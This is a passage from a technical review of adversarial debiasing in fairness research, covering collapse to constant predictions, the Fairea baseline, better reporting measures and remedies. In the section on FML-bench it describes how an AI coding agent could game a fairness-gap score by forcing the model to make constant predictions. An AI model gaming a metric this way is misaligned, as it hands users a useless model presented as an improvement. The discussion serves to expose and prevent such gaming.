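Han and colleagues concluded that adversarial debiasing achieved the best fairness of the methods they tested, and that researchers underestimate the tension between fairness and accuracy. The first conclusion is weaker when a constant is included in the comparison, because a constant scores perfectly on both of their fairness measures. The second doesn't follow from the Adult result for sex, because most of the debiased model's loss of accuracy was avoidable. The equal-rate rule built from Zhang and colleagues' counts has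 a parity gap of zero and is 3.9 points more accurate than a constant, while the debiased model is only 1.1 points more accurate than its constant.

The adversary weight may have contributed. Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against fairness using weights from 10 to 180. These are all above 6.6, the weight at which a constant starts to outperform the ordinary regression on Adult, though a constant is still not the best predictor at those weights.

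### A near-constant result on German credit

In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used boosted decision trees as the predictor and logistic regression as the adversary. They repeated five-fold cross-validation with 50 random seeds. For each dataset, they searched for the adversary weight that brought the ratio of the groups' selection rates close to 1. They describe the target as equalized odds, but this ratio measures demographic parity.

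| Dataset and protected attribute | Ordinary accuracy | Debiased accuracy | Constant (calculated) | Selection-rate ratio before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 70.55% | 69.80% | 70.0% | 0.82 → 1.003 |
| Adult, sex | 80.36% | 78.02% | 76.1% | 0.00 → 1.03 |
| COMPAS, race | 66.29% | 65.88% | about 55% | 0.70 → 1.000 |

The German credit dataset has 1,000 applicants, of whom 70% are good credit risks. The debiased model is slightly less accurate than approving everyone would be. The ratio also suggests that the model approves almost everyone. Each test fold has only about 40 applicants from the younger group, so rejecting one of them would move the ratio by about 0.03. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the average ratio is only ±0.0009, about a tenth as wide as before debiasing, which is hard to explain unless rejections were very rare.

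The ordinary model was only half a point better than a constant, so it had little to lose from debiasing. Eberhard and colleagues also propose a "fairness adjuster", which changes a finished model's predictions, and they show that it matches adversarial debiasing on all three datasets. On German credit the adjuster scored 69.77%, so the match there is between two models that both perform like a constant, which weakens the comparison.

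On Adult, the debiased model kept 45% of the ordinary model's gain over a constant prediction, and that gain was itself less than half the usual size. The ratio of 0.00 before debiasing means that the ordinary model predicted a high income for essentially no women, so its predictions for them were already constant. Debiasing made it predict a high income for some women. On COMPAS, where the labels are nearly balanced, the debiased model kept almost all of the gain.

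### Reoffending, diabetes and COVID-19

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018) reported an early success in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*. They predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, with race as the protected attribute. Their predictor had two hidden layers of 256 units, the adversary received its output, and λ was 1. The table also includes the COMPAS risk scores that courts used.

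| | AUC | Gap in share labelled high-risk | False negative gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS scores | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary network | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Debiased network | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Constant (calculated) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The debiased network came close to satisfying demographic parity and equalized odds together. Its AUC of 0.70 rules out a useless model, which can also come close to satisfying both. Accuracy stayed at 70%, compared with about 55% for a constant prediction on the FFB version of the COMPAS data. Wadsworth and colleagues had tuned the network sizes, the learning rate and λ to reach this result. When they attached the adversary to a hidden layer instead, training was less stable and needed more tuning.

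*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) also avoided collapse but found no clear improvement in fairness. The study used records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 65.1% of whom did not have diabetes, and applied gradient reversal with λ = 0.2 to remove information about three age groups. Over five random seeds, the debiased network averaged 74.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.81, compared with 75.6% and 0.82 for an ordinary logistic regression. The network kept about 94% of the regression's accuracy gain over a constant prediction of no diabetes.

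Fairness here meant a small gap between the highest and lowest true positive rates of the age groups. The average gap fell from 32.8 points to 30.3, but its standard deviation across seeds was about 27 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. On the main test split, the gap rose from 10.0 points to 21.5. That split included only nine women over 50 with diabetes, so each one changed their group's rate by 11 points.

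A constant guess is also a useful baseline for the adversary. In the diabetes study, the adversary identified a woman's age group correctly in 61.7% of cases, which Yata and colleagues took as partial suppression of the information about age. Always guessing "under 30" would have been right for 46.8% of the main test split, so the network still revealed a good deal about age. They also chose λ using results on the test data and tried no values above 0.4, so the study provides little evidence about the stronger weights at which collapse is more likely.

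Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained models to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 and tried to equalise true and false positive rates across ethnic groups. They tested the models on 72,223 patients from four groups of English hospitals. AUC was between 0.86 and 0.89 with and without the adversary. The fairness improvements were mostly small. At Oxford, the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates fell from 3.9 points to 2.2, but at the other three it fell by only 0.1 points.

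Accuracy is a misleading way to compare these models with a constant prediction. In Portsmouth, 5.3% of the patients had COVID-19, so always predicting "no" would be right 94.7% of the time. The models were right for only about two thirds of the patients, because Yang and colleagues had set the threshold to find 90% of infections during training. A better measure for a test meant to rule out infection is the share of patients predicted negative who are uninfected. This share was above 98% for the models and would be between 88% and 96% for a constant "no", depending on the hospital group.

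### How common collapse is

The hard predictions collapsed fully or almost fully in both KDD Census experiments, on German credit, on the celebrity photographs, and on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, though in the Adult case a small gain over a constant remained. Collapse is therefore a repeated outcome, but not the usual one. The ACS, COMPAS, diabetes and COVID-19 models all remained useful, as did the Adult models of Zhang and colleagues and those of Zhao and Gordon up to λ = 5.

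Partial losses are at least as common on Adult. Fairlearn's tuned model, the boosted trees and Han and colleagues' race-debiased model all kept roughly half, or slightly less, of an ordinary model's accuracy gain over a constant prediction. The selection rate of Fairlearn's model confirms that it moved towards a constant "no". For the other two, accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether they did the same or made noisier predictions, as Zhao and Gordon's λ = 50 model did.

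Collapse of the hard predictions is better documented, and it is much less clear whether the probabilities themselves ever become constant. They did not on KDD Census, and most of the other experiments with poor accuracy lack a measure, such as AUC, that would show whether they did.

These results are too few and too similar to give a failure rate. Most use the Adult dataset, whose label imbalance makes collapse both likely and hard to see. Researchers usually tune the adversary weight and network before they report a model, as Wadsworth and colleagues did, and Fairlearn's code is written to keep training until a run passes its checks. Tables of final results omit the runs that collapsed during tuning, so the published record probably understates how often a first attempt fails.

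Reviewers and authors can also overlook a result that is no better than a constant prediction. Han, Chi and colleagues collected the accuracies reported in five earlier papers on fair learning. The lowest figure for Adult was about 68%, and two of the three figures for German credit were about 69%. A constant prediction scores at least 75% on Adult and 70% on German credit.

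## How to test a debiased model against a constant baseline

If a debiased model is compared only with an ordinary model, it is easy to miss that it performs like a constant. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a benchmark that gradually turns an ordinary model into a constant. A debiased model should offer a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the crude intermediate models.

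### How Fairea works

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used Fairea and describe the procedure:

1. Train an ordinary model and measure its accuracy and its unfairness, for example its demographic parity gap.
2. Replace a random 10% of its predictions with the more common label, and measure both again.
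3. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on. At 100%, the model is a constant.
4. Plot accuracy against unfairness and join the points into a baseline.
5. Plot the debiased model. If it lies above the baseline, it is more accurate than a randomly overwritten model with the same unfairness.

They trained each ordinary model 50 times, repeated the overwriting 50 times for each share, and averaged the results.

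The counts that Zhang and colleagues published for their ordinary logistic regression on Adult are enough for an example. Overwriting a share m of the predictions with "no" leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − m of the parity gap and the same fraction of the accuracy gain over a constant. The baseline is therefore a straight line:

| Share overwritten with "no" | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
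|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary regression) | 86.0% | 17.2 points |
| 20% | 84.1% | 13.8 points |
| 50% | 81.2% | 8.6 points |
| 80% | 78.3% | 3.4 points |
| 100% (constant) | 76.4% | 0 |

The debiased model had an accuracy of 84.5% and a gap of 10.0 points. Overwriting 42% of the ordinary regression's predictions with a constant gives the same gap but an accuracy of 82.0%, so the debiased model is 2.5 points more accurate than the baseline.

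maxhort's *Fairea* repository, which contains the code and raw results, also has results for overwriting predictions with the less common label and with random labels. On Adult, those baselines would end at accuracies of 23.6% and 50%, respectively, so the more common label gives the hardest baseline to beat.

Fairea sorts debiased models into five categories:

- Win-win: more accurate and less biased than the ordinary model.
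- Good trade-off: less biased and less accurate, but above the line.
- Poor trade-off: less biased and less accurate, and below the line.
- Inverted trade-off: more accurate but more biased.
- Lose-lose: less accurate and more biased.

When the trade-off is good, Fairea also scores it by drawing a vertical and a horizontal line from the debiased model to the baseline and measuring the area enclosed by the two lines and the baseline. A larger area means a better trade-off.

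### Results for 12 and 17 methods

Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied bias mitigation methods and found poor results in 49% of cases. In 15% of cases, the method gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the baseline of random overwriting. In the other 34%, it lowered accuracy and increased bias.

Hort and colleagues ran adversarial debiasing at several parameter values. Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods, including AIF360's version of adversarial debiasing, on eight tasks with seven kinds of model, and ran each combination 50 times. Adversarial debiasing had an average rank of 5 for preserving accuracy, but 10 for reducing the demographic parity gap and 13 for reducing the gaps in equal opportunity and average odds. The average odds gap is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. A constant predictor would have ranked first on all three fairness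 measures, so the adversarially debiased models had typically debiased too little rather than collapsed. AIF360's low default adversary weight of 0.1 could explain this.

The results also varied widely between tasks. Across models and pairs of measures, adversarial debiasing achieved the best trade-off of all the methods in 63% of comparisons on COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, but in none on COMPAS with sex or on German credit. Overall, it came first in 16% of comparisons, while the most successful method came first in 30%.

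### Why the line is easy to beat

Random overwriting loses more accuracy than necessary because it ignores group membership. To reduce the gap between men and women on Adult, it cancels correct "yes" predictions for women as well as men, although women already receive too few. Each point of parity gap removed this way lowers accuracy by 0.56 points. Cancelling only men's "yes" predictions at random reduces that loss to 0.33 points. At a gap of 10.0 points, this method is 83.7% accurate, which cuts the lead of Zhang and colleagues' debiased model from 2.5 points to 0.8.

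Even a largely collapsed model can pass the Fairea test. Fairlearn's tuned model found only 28% of high earners, but it lies about 2.6 points above the Fairea line. The sex-debiased models that Han and colleagues trained on Adult averaged 76.3% accuracy with a parity gap of 0.31 points. The line drawn from their ordinary model is at 75.4% accuracy for that gap, so this near-constant result would count as a good trade-off under Fairea. Near the constant end of the line, a model needs only a few correct "yes" predictions to be above it.

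A theorem by Pinzón and colleagues explains the weakness. When the data have finitely many possible values, all attainable combinations of error and true positive rate gap form a convex polygon. Fairea's baseline for equal opportunity is a straight line through that polygon, while the best trade-offs lie on its edge. In populations where no fair classifier beats a constant, the baseline can run along the edge, and then no method could pass the test.

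*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of ten fairness methods, describes Fairea's line as a baseline for the "worst possible" trade-off. It points to a stronger baseline from earlier work by Cruz and Hardt, who took the best ordinary classifiers and gave each group its own threshold. Methods that change the data or the training never achieved a better trade-off. However, group thresholds require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which Defrance, Buyl and De Bie consider often infeasible. A debiased model that doesn't need this information may still be useful if its trade-off is only slightly worse.

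In later studies, the best methods have almost always beaten Fairea's line. *FITNESS* (2023) reports that its own method beat the line in 96.72% of cases and that the strongest competitor, MAAT, did so in 91.28%. Success rates this high make it hard to distinguish good methods from very good ones.

Fairea also doesn't work with every measure. Chen and colleagues could not build a baseline for the difference in error rates, because a constant prediction's error rates differ between groups by as much as the groups' base rates do. They excluded measures that concern only one label, because replacing predictions with "no", for example, raises recall for "no" even as the model gets worse.

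### Measures that expose a constant

Several simple measures show directly whether a model has become a constant. The table gives their values on the Adult test records, with the ordinary regression for comparison:

| Measure | Constant "no" | Ordinary regression | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0% | 19.7% | hard predictions |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77.7% | hard predictions |
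| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | hard predictions |
| Matthews correlation | 0 by convention | 0.59 | hard predictions |
| Women's accuracy minus their own constant's (89.1%) | 0 | 3.8 points | hard predictions |
| Men's accuracy minus their own constant's (70.0%) | 0 | 12.6 points | hard predictions |
| AUC | 0.5 | needs probabilities | soft predictions |
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 0 | needs probabilities | soft predictions |

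The selection rate is the quickest check, and a rate near 0% or 100% is a clear warning. But a normal selection rate doesn't prove that a model is useful, since a model could select the right number of people at random.

Balanced accuracy also detects random selection. Any hard prediction that is independent of the true label has equal true and false positive rates, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The Matthews correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and true labels, is zero for every such prediction.

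Macro-F1 is harder to interpret. It averages the F1 scores of the two labels, each of which combines precision (the share of people given the label who have it) with recall (the share of people with the label who are given it). A constant scores 0 on the label it never predicts, so if the more common label has share p, the best constant's macro-F1 is p / (1 + p). Random predictions can score higher, up to 0.50 if they assign each label as often as it occurs. A macro-F1 of 0.48 on Adult therefore beats a constant but isn't evidence that the model is useful.

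Comparing the model's accuracy in each group with the accuracy of always predicting that group's most common label shows which group benefits from the model. With Zhao and Gordon's model at λ = 50, the whole accuracy gain came from predictions for men. The most common label can differ between groups. If most men had a positive label and most women a negative one, predicting "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman would match both baselines but produce a parity gap of 100 points.

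None of the measures based on hard predictions can separate a lost ranking from a badly placed threshold, but AUC can, because it depends only on the order of the soft predictions:

- If balanced accuracy is about 50% and AUC is well above 0.5, the model still ranks people and the threshold is in the wrong place.
- If both are at chance, the model has lost its ranking.

The AUC must come from the model's predicted probabilities. If the software returns only yes-or-no predictions, AUC equals balanced accuracy, and a threshold problem can't be told apart from a total collapse.

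AUC should also be calculated separately for each group. A model that outputs 0.10 for every woman and 0.30 for every man on Adult has an overall AUC of 0.62, because men more often have high incomes. Within each group its AUC is 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between people of the same sex.

The standard deviation of the soft predictions is useful alongside AUC but can be misleading on its own, because predictions that all fall between 0.239 and 0.241 may still rank everyone correctly, and widely spread predictions may be noise.

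A direct way to confirm a threshold problem is to choose a new threshold on validation data, such as the one at which the selection rate equals the base rate, and then recalculate balanced accuracy on the test data. The fairness measures also need recalculating, since the parity gap at the old threshold may have been zero only because nobody scored above it.

### How one extra score changed the German credit result

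Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Adversaries*, tested a debiasing method of their own against an ordinary network and a network trained with gradient reversal. They reported macro-F1 as well as accuracy, because a majority rule already reaches 70% accuracy on German credit. Their results on that dataset were:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
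|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.5% | 0.624 | 0.018 | 0.198 |
| Gradient reversal | 71.0% | 0.415 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Their method | 73.0% | 0.640 | 0.006 | 0.175 |

The gradient reversal model's results match those of a model that always predicts the same label. A constant that is right for 71% of people has a macro-F1 of 0.71 / 1.71 = 0.415, exactly the reported value. The ratio of the groups' selection rates was a division by zero, which happens when a model gives nobody the positive label. Without the macro-F1 column, gradient reversal would look like a clear improvement on the ordinary network, since it is slightly more accurate and scores as perfectly fair. Delobelle and colleagues did not identify the model as a constant, although the macro-F1 they reported makes it possible to do so.

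The table also includes results from earlier papers, but not their macro-F1 scores. On Adult, an earlier gradient reversal method had an accuracy of 75.4% with a parity gap of 0.000, and a method based on random forests had 75.3% with the same gap. On German credit, the random forest method had an accuracy of 70.0%, again with a gap of 0.000. A constant prediction would score almost the same in all three cases, so accuracy and the parity gap alone cannot rule out that these models made constant predictions.

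A model can also be less accurate than a constant baseline but have a higher macro-F1. On Adult, for example, Delobelle and colleagues' gradient reversal network was 61.2% accurate, about 15 points below a constant, with a macro-F1 of 0.518. It had not collapsed, but its macro-F1 was barely better than that of random selection at the base rate.

### When AI agents optimise the score

The choice of score matters even more when a program searches for the best result. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that propose changes to machine learning code, run the experiments and use the results to plan further changes. One of its eight tasks is to improve AIF360's adversarial debiasing on COMPAS. The agent's instructions are to minimise the average odds gap while "maintaining or improving Balanced Accuracy".

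If the score depended only on the fairness gap, an agent could get a perfect score by making the predictor constant. It could raise the adversary weight until training collapsed, or add a large number to the predictor's final bias so that everyone received the same label. Zou and colleagues make the evaluation files read-only, but this wouldn't help, because the evaluation code would correctly calculate a gap of zero. Scoring balanced accuracy as well would expose the collapse, because it would fall to 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be a weaker safeguard, because a constant prediction is right for about 55% of people in COMPAS.

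The results table in *FML-bench* lists only the gap for this task. The original method had a gap of 0.379. Four of the five agents, which ran on models from mid-2025, reduced it to between 0.039 and 0.100, and the fifth made no improvement. None of these gaps is zero, so the best models did not make exactly constant predictions. But the table omits their balanced accuracy, so it doesn't show how useful they remained.

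A collapsed model can be selected even if the agent doesn't try to exploit the score. Each agent had up to 100 attempts in each of three rounds, and Zou and colleagues selected the attempt with the best target score on the test data. If one attempt collapsed by accident, choosing the lowest gap would select it. The general prompt for one agent, Claude Code, increases the risk because it contains an instruction to ignore all other metrics if the user names specific targets. Naming only the gap would therefore conflict with the instruction to preserve balanced accuracy.

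A safer rule is to first discard every attempt whose balanced accuracy is below the original model's, then choose the remaining attempt with the lowest gap. Both steps should use validation data, because the lowest of up to 300 gaps on the test data will partly reflect luck.

### What to report

**Rows.** A results table needs at least four kinds of model:

1. The best constant, with its accuracy calculated on the same test records.
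2. A well-tuned ordinary model. A poor one makes the debiased model look better and also lowers Fairea's line.
3. The ordinary model with a separate threshold for each group, set to reach the same fairness gap as the debiased model.
4. The debiased model at several adversary weights.

Comparing methods requires testing more than one adversary weight. *Fair Enough* (2023) plotted accuracy against fairness for three adversarial methods and found that the curves crossed, so the best method varied along the curves.

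**Measures.** For every row, the table should give:

- accuracy, and the share of the ordinary model's gain over a constant that remains;
- balanced accuracy;
- the selection rate and accuracy in each group, beside that group's own constant;
- AUC overall and within each group, calculated from the probabilities;
- the fairness gap that the method was meant to reduce.

*ABCFair* already follows part of this advice by scoring hard predictions on accuracy and soft ones on AUC, and by measuring fairness on both.

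Researchers who also claim that the model hides the protected attribute should test this with a newly trained adversary. On COMPAS, Delobelle and colleagues' original adversary had an AUC of 0.44 for predicting race from the gradient reversal network's hidden layer, but a new classifier reached 0.92, compared with only 0.71 for the same test on the ordinary network. Given only a constant, even a new adversary would have an AUC of 0.5.

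Adversarial debiasing results vary so much between random seeds that a single run is weak evidence. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, the equal opportunity gap for adversarial debiasing on Adult had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. With ten runs, the average gap would still have a standard error of 2.7 points. Detecting rare collapses takes more runs. If one run in ten collapses, five runs will include no collapse 59% of the time, and twenty runs 12%. Twenty runs is therefore a reasonable minimum for small datasets such as Adult.

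An average over runs can hide a collapse, so the paper should also plot every run or state how many collapsed. Counting them requires a definition of collapse chosen in advance, such as balanced accuracy below 55%. The count should also include tuning runs, listed separately, because they show how often a new user is likely to encounter the problem.

A common rule is to choose the fairest model whose accuracy loss stays within a set limit. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) applies this rule to validation data with limits of 5% and 10%. On Adult, where the ordinary regression's accuracy is 86.0%, a limit of 10 percentage points would admit a constant baseline, and the rule would then select it because its fairness gap is zero. On German credit, even a limit of 1 point can admit one, since Eberhard and colleagues' ordinary model was only about half a point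 more accurate than a constant.

Measuring the loss against the constant solves this problem. The rule could require a model to keep at least 80% of the ordinary model's gain in balanced accuracy over the constant's 50%. Among the models that qualify, it would then select the one with the smallest fairness gap. The 80% threshold is a judgement that depends on the application, but a constant keeps none of the gain, so it fails any threshold above 0%.

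Researchers should set the rule before they look at the test data, and then test the chosen model once per seed. If no model qualifies, they should say so and report the full curve. The cause may be the training method or the data, and the row with group-specific thresholds helps to tell which. If that row keeps a substantial gain at the same fairness gap, a better predictor exists and the adversarial training failed to find it.

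## What prevents the collapse, and at what cost

The smallest remedies keep the adversary but change its weight, the stopping rule or the rest of the loss. Larger ones change the definition of fairness, replace the adversary with a formula, or keep the training unchanged and adjust the decision thresholds afterwards.

### Adapting the adversary weight

Zhang and colleagues' √t schedule keeps the penalty weak only briefly and continues to raise its weight even if the predictor has already become useless. An adaptive weight adjusts to the predictor's current state.

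Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, update the weight after every pass through the data. They divide the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher one, which gives a ratio r, and set

λ ← λ + η(τ − r)/τ, kept between 0.1 and 1.0

Here τ is the target ratio and η is a step size. λ rises when the groups' selection rates are too far apart and falls once r passes the target. The upper limit on λ probably matters as much as the adaptation. On Adult, a constant prediction scores better on the objective than the ordinary regression only when λ is above 6.6, which a limit of 1 rules out.

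The ratio r is a risky signal for adjusting λ. If a model predicts "yes" for everyone, r is 1 and λ falls, which helps the predictor recover. In the earlier example of a model with only 15 "yes" predictions on Adult, r is 0.5, so with τ = 0.8 the rule raises λ even though the model has nearly collapsed. If a model predicts "no" for everyone, r is undefined and the outcome depends on how the software handles division by zero. A rule based on the difference between the selection rates would lower λ in all three cases.

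Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague tested the method on applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine, with low income and first-generation status as the protected attributes. Their predictor and adversary were Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection rather than a single number. On the larger dataset, of 26,243 applications, their best model had 82.5% accuracy, an AUC of 0.87 and selection-rate ratios above 99%. An ordinary adversarially trained network had 74.9% to 78.6% accuracy and AUCs between 0.63 and 0.72.

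These results are weak evidence for the adaptive weight. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague credit it with much of the improvement, but their ablation varies only the shape of the curves, so the new architecture could explain the difference. Two details in the results table also look wrong:

- For the best model, the table gives a ratio of 99.25% and a demographic parity gap of 3.2 points for low-income applicants. A ratio of 99.25% allows a gap of at most 0.75 points, so the two figures cannot describe the same hard predictions.
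- On the smaller dataset, the ordinary network's accuracy and AUC agree to within 0.02 points with all three optimisers. This would happen if its AUC came from hard predictions on evenly split labels. If so, the low AUCs on the larger dataset are balanced accuracies, and the comparison with the new networks is unfair.

The published pseudocode also trains the adversary first, then keeps it fixed while the predictor makes its passes through the data. The predictor can therefore exploit an outdated adversary for many updates, and adapting λ does not correct this.

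### Stopping at an acceptable selection rate

The stopping rule in Fairlearn's tutorial accepts selection rates between 1% and 99%. A limit of 1% excludes very little, because a model's true positive rate can't exceed its selection rate divided by the base rate. On the Adult test records, where the base rate is 23.6%, this gives:

| Selection rate | Highest possible share of high earners found | Highest possible accuracy |
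|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2% | 77.4% |
| 3.6% | 15.3% | 80.0% |
| 11.8% | 50% | 88.2% |
| 23.6% | 100% | 100% |

A model that finds one in every 24 high earners and predicts "no" for everyone else can therefore pass the 1% limit. Also requiring 80% accuracy would still allow a model that misses 85% of high earners. A minimum selection rate of half the base rate would rule out both models but not random selection, so the stopping rule also needs a minimum balanced accuracy.

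Even a strict selection rule can only be applied to the models that training produces. If the predictor collapses early and stays collapsed, no model will satisfy the rule.

### Adding a covariance penalty

Another safeguard is a second fairness penalty that does not depend on the adversary. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) use one in *FairITR* to train treatment rules, which recommend one of several treatments to each person. Their adversary takes the network's last hidden layer as input. The extra penalty is the squared covariance between each of the network's outputs and the protected attribute, averaged over the outputs. With two groups, each covariance is proportional to the difference between the groups' means for that output.

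Because of the square, this penalty alone can never hold the predictor at an exact constant. When the predictor moves a small step ε from a constant towards a useful score, the task loss falls in proportion to ε, while the penalty rises only in proportion to ε². For small enough ε, the fall is larger than the rise.

A covariance penalty can still push the predictor very close to a constant. In the earlier example with a single feature x, the best outputs are 0.30 and 0.70 without a penalty, 0.39 and 0.61 with a covariance weight of 10, and 0.48 and 0.52 with a weight of 100. At a threshold of 0.5, the hard predictions are the same in all three cases, so the parity gap stays at 20 points. On Adult, where the base rate is far below 0.5, the same shrinkage would turn every hard prediction into "no". The penalty preserves some information in the soft predictions but does not guarantee that the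 hard ones are fair or useful.

The experiments covered 5,735 critically ill patients, 64,000 customers in an email marketing trial and 19,435 stroke patients. On the email and stroke data, removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty made treatment assignment less equal between groups. On the email data, raising the weight on the covariance penalty steadily reduced the disparity, to about 2 points at a weight of 10, but outcomes worsened somewhat. Raising the adversary weight helped only up to 0.05, after which both fairness and outcomes generally got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that a large adversary weight makes adversarial training more unstable.

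The safeguard was meant to address unstable fairness and was not tested as a way to prevent collapse. A constant rule, which gives everyone the same treatment, would have zero disparity, but the results do not include one. On the email data, between 18.25% and 18.40% of customers visited the website under each of the ten methods. Yet the methods' disparities ranged from 3 to 50 points, so they must have assigned the three campaigns quite differently. Which campaign a customer received apparently had little effect on visits, and a constant rule might have done just as well.

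### Letting the adversary see the true label

Giving the adversary the true label changes the target from demographic parity to equalized odds, which allows the predictor to select more people from the group with the higher base rate. This reduces the advantage of constant predictions, as the higher break-even weights on Adult showed.

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares two aims for a model's internal representation. Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group, which implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same label, which implies equalized odds.

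Their tabular experiments used normalizing flows, networks whose output distributions can be calculated exactly, because most other methods fail to remove the group information. The results therefore show the effects of the two aims without the instability of an adversary. To make base rates more unequal, the researchers deleted half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. They also chose thresholds on validation data, so the parity gaps are larger than at the usual 0.5. Gaps are in percentage points:

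| Data and model | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.79 | 4 | 40 | 49 |
| Adult, class-conditional | 0.86 | 17 | 8 | 40 |
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.90 | 30 | 5 | 27 |
| Dutch census, marginal | 0.71 | 1 | 31 | 63 |
| Dutch census, class-conditional | 0.89 | 27 | 3 | 34 |

None of these models collapsed. Marginal invariance lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 across five tabular datasets, and the lowest AUC was 0.64. So even a strong push towards demographic parity does not have to produce constant predictions.

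The marginal models equalized selection rates but introduced new inequalities. On the Dutch data, the equalized odds gap grew from 5 points to 31. A constant prediction has no gap on either measure, so a large equalized odds gap beside a tiny parity gap is a sign that a model has not collapsed. On COMPAS, however, the equalized odds gap fell from 15 points to 11. It also halved in both of the study's chest X-ray tasks, although the precision gap roughly doubled in the X-ray tasks.

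Class-conditional invariance kept the AUC within 0.03 of the ordinary model's, but it can hide real differences between patients. It requires the representation to have the same distribution among the sick patients of both groups. If sick patients tend to be more severely ill in one group than in the other, a mild case in one group can end up with the same representation as a severe case in the other. Predicted probabilities also became less well calibrated within groups. On Adult, the gap in calibration error between the groups rose from 2 points to 15, compared with 23 under marginal invariance.

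Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance, and advise against it unless base rates are nearly equal. The class-conditional aim is a good but incomplete safeguard against collapse. A constant prediction still gives the adversary its highest possible loss, so a badly trained run can collapse to one. The aim also assumes the labels are correct. If past discrimination affected who received a positive label, equalized odds lets the predictor reproduce that difference.

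### Replacing the adversary with a direct penalty

A formula that measures the difference between the groups' predictions removes the need for a second network, and with it the lag and the cycles. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proposes the penalty

D(p, q) = −ln [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

where p and q are the distributions of soft predictions in the two groups. D is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. During training, a kernel estimates it from each batch by comparing all pairs of predictions and counting two as similar if they lie within roughly a chosen width σ of each other.

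When predictions are nearly constant and σ is fixed, D is approximately the squared difference between the groups' mean predictions divided by σ², so it shrinks as quickly as the covariance penalty. The next table compares several penalties when the predictor moves a small distance ε from a constant towards a score related to both the label and the group.

| Penalty | How it grows | Can it pull the predictor back to the constant? |
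|---|---|---|
| Perfect adversary | jumps to a fixed amount | no, but the constant is a local optimum |
| Adversary with a limited slope | in proportion to ε | yes, above some weight |
| Absolute difference in mean predictions | in proportion to ε | yes, above some weight |
| Squared difference or squared covariance | in proportion to ε² | no |
| Cauchy-Schwarz with fixed σ | in proportion to ε² | no |

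The choice of σ can undo this advantage. The paper uses the median heuristic, which sets σ from the typical distance between predictions. If the software recalculates σ for each batch, σ shrinks with that distance, and the penalty jumps as it does with a perfect adversary.

The paper's experiments on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, allow a direct comparison. The accuracy of a constant prediction follows from the label ratio, and so does the share of the accuracy gain over that constant that the debiased model keeps.

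| Model | Accuracy | Gain over constant kept | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.6% | 100% | 0.91 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% | 61% | 0.83 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on the difference in means | 82.4% | 69% | 0.87 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Penalty on mutual information | 81.8% | 63% | 0.85 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.3% | 78% | 0.90 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
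| Constant "no" (calculated) | 75.2% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The adversarial model lost 4 points of accuracy and remained unfair. Its average parity gap was the same as without debiasing, and its equal opportunity gap was larger. Its AUC of 0.83 rules out a general collapse.

The models trained with the three direct penalties all nearly closed the parity gap and still performed much better than a constant predictor. The Cauchy-Schwarz model also had a small equal opportunity gap, but this measure ignores false positives. Because base rates on Adult differ so much between men and women, a useful model with nearly equal selection rates and true positive rates must have a higher false positive rate for women.

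The comparison may understate how well adversarial debiasing can perform. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.01 with Adam for its tabular experiments, ten times the starting rate in AIF360 and Fairlearn. A direct penalty can work at this rate, but adversarial training often can't. If the adversarial model used the same rate, it might have done much better with a lower rate and more careful tuning.

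Direct penalties can also reduce accuracy substantially. In a task that predicts whether people in celebrity photographs are "attractive", the ordinary network's selection rates for men and women differed by 52 percentage points. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty cut this gap to 1 point but kept only about half of the network's accuracy gain over a constant prediction. The penalty on the difference in means kept about 40% of that gain.

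### Collapse without an adversary

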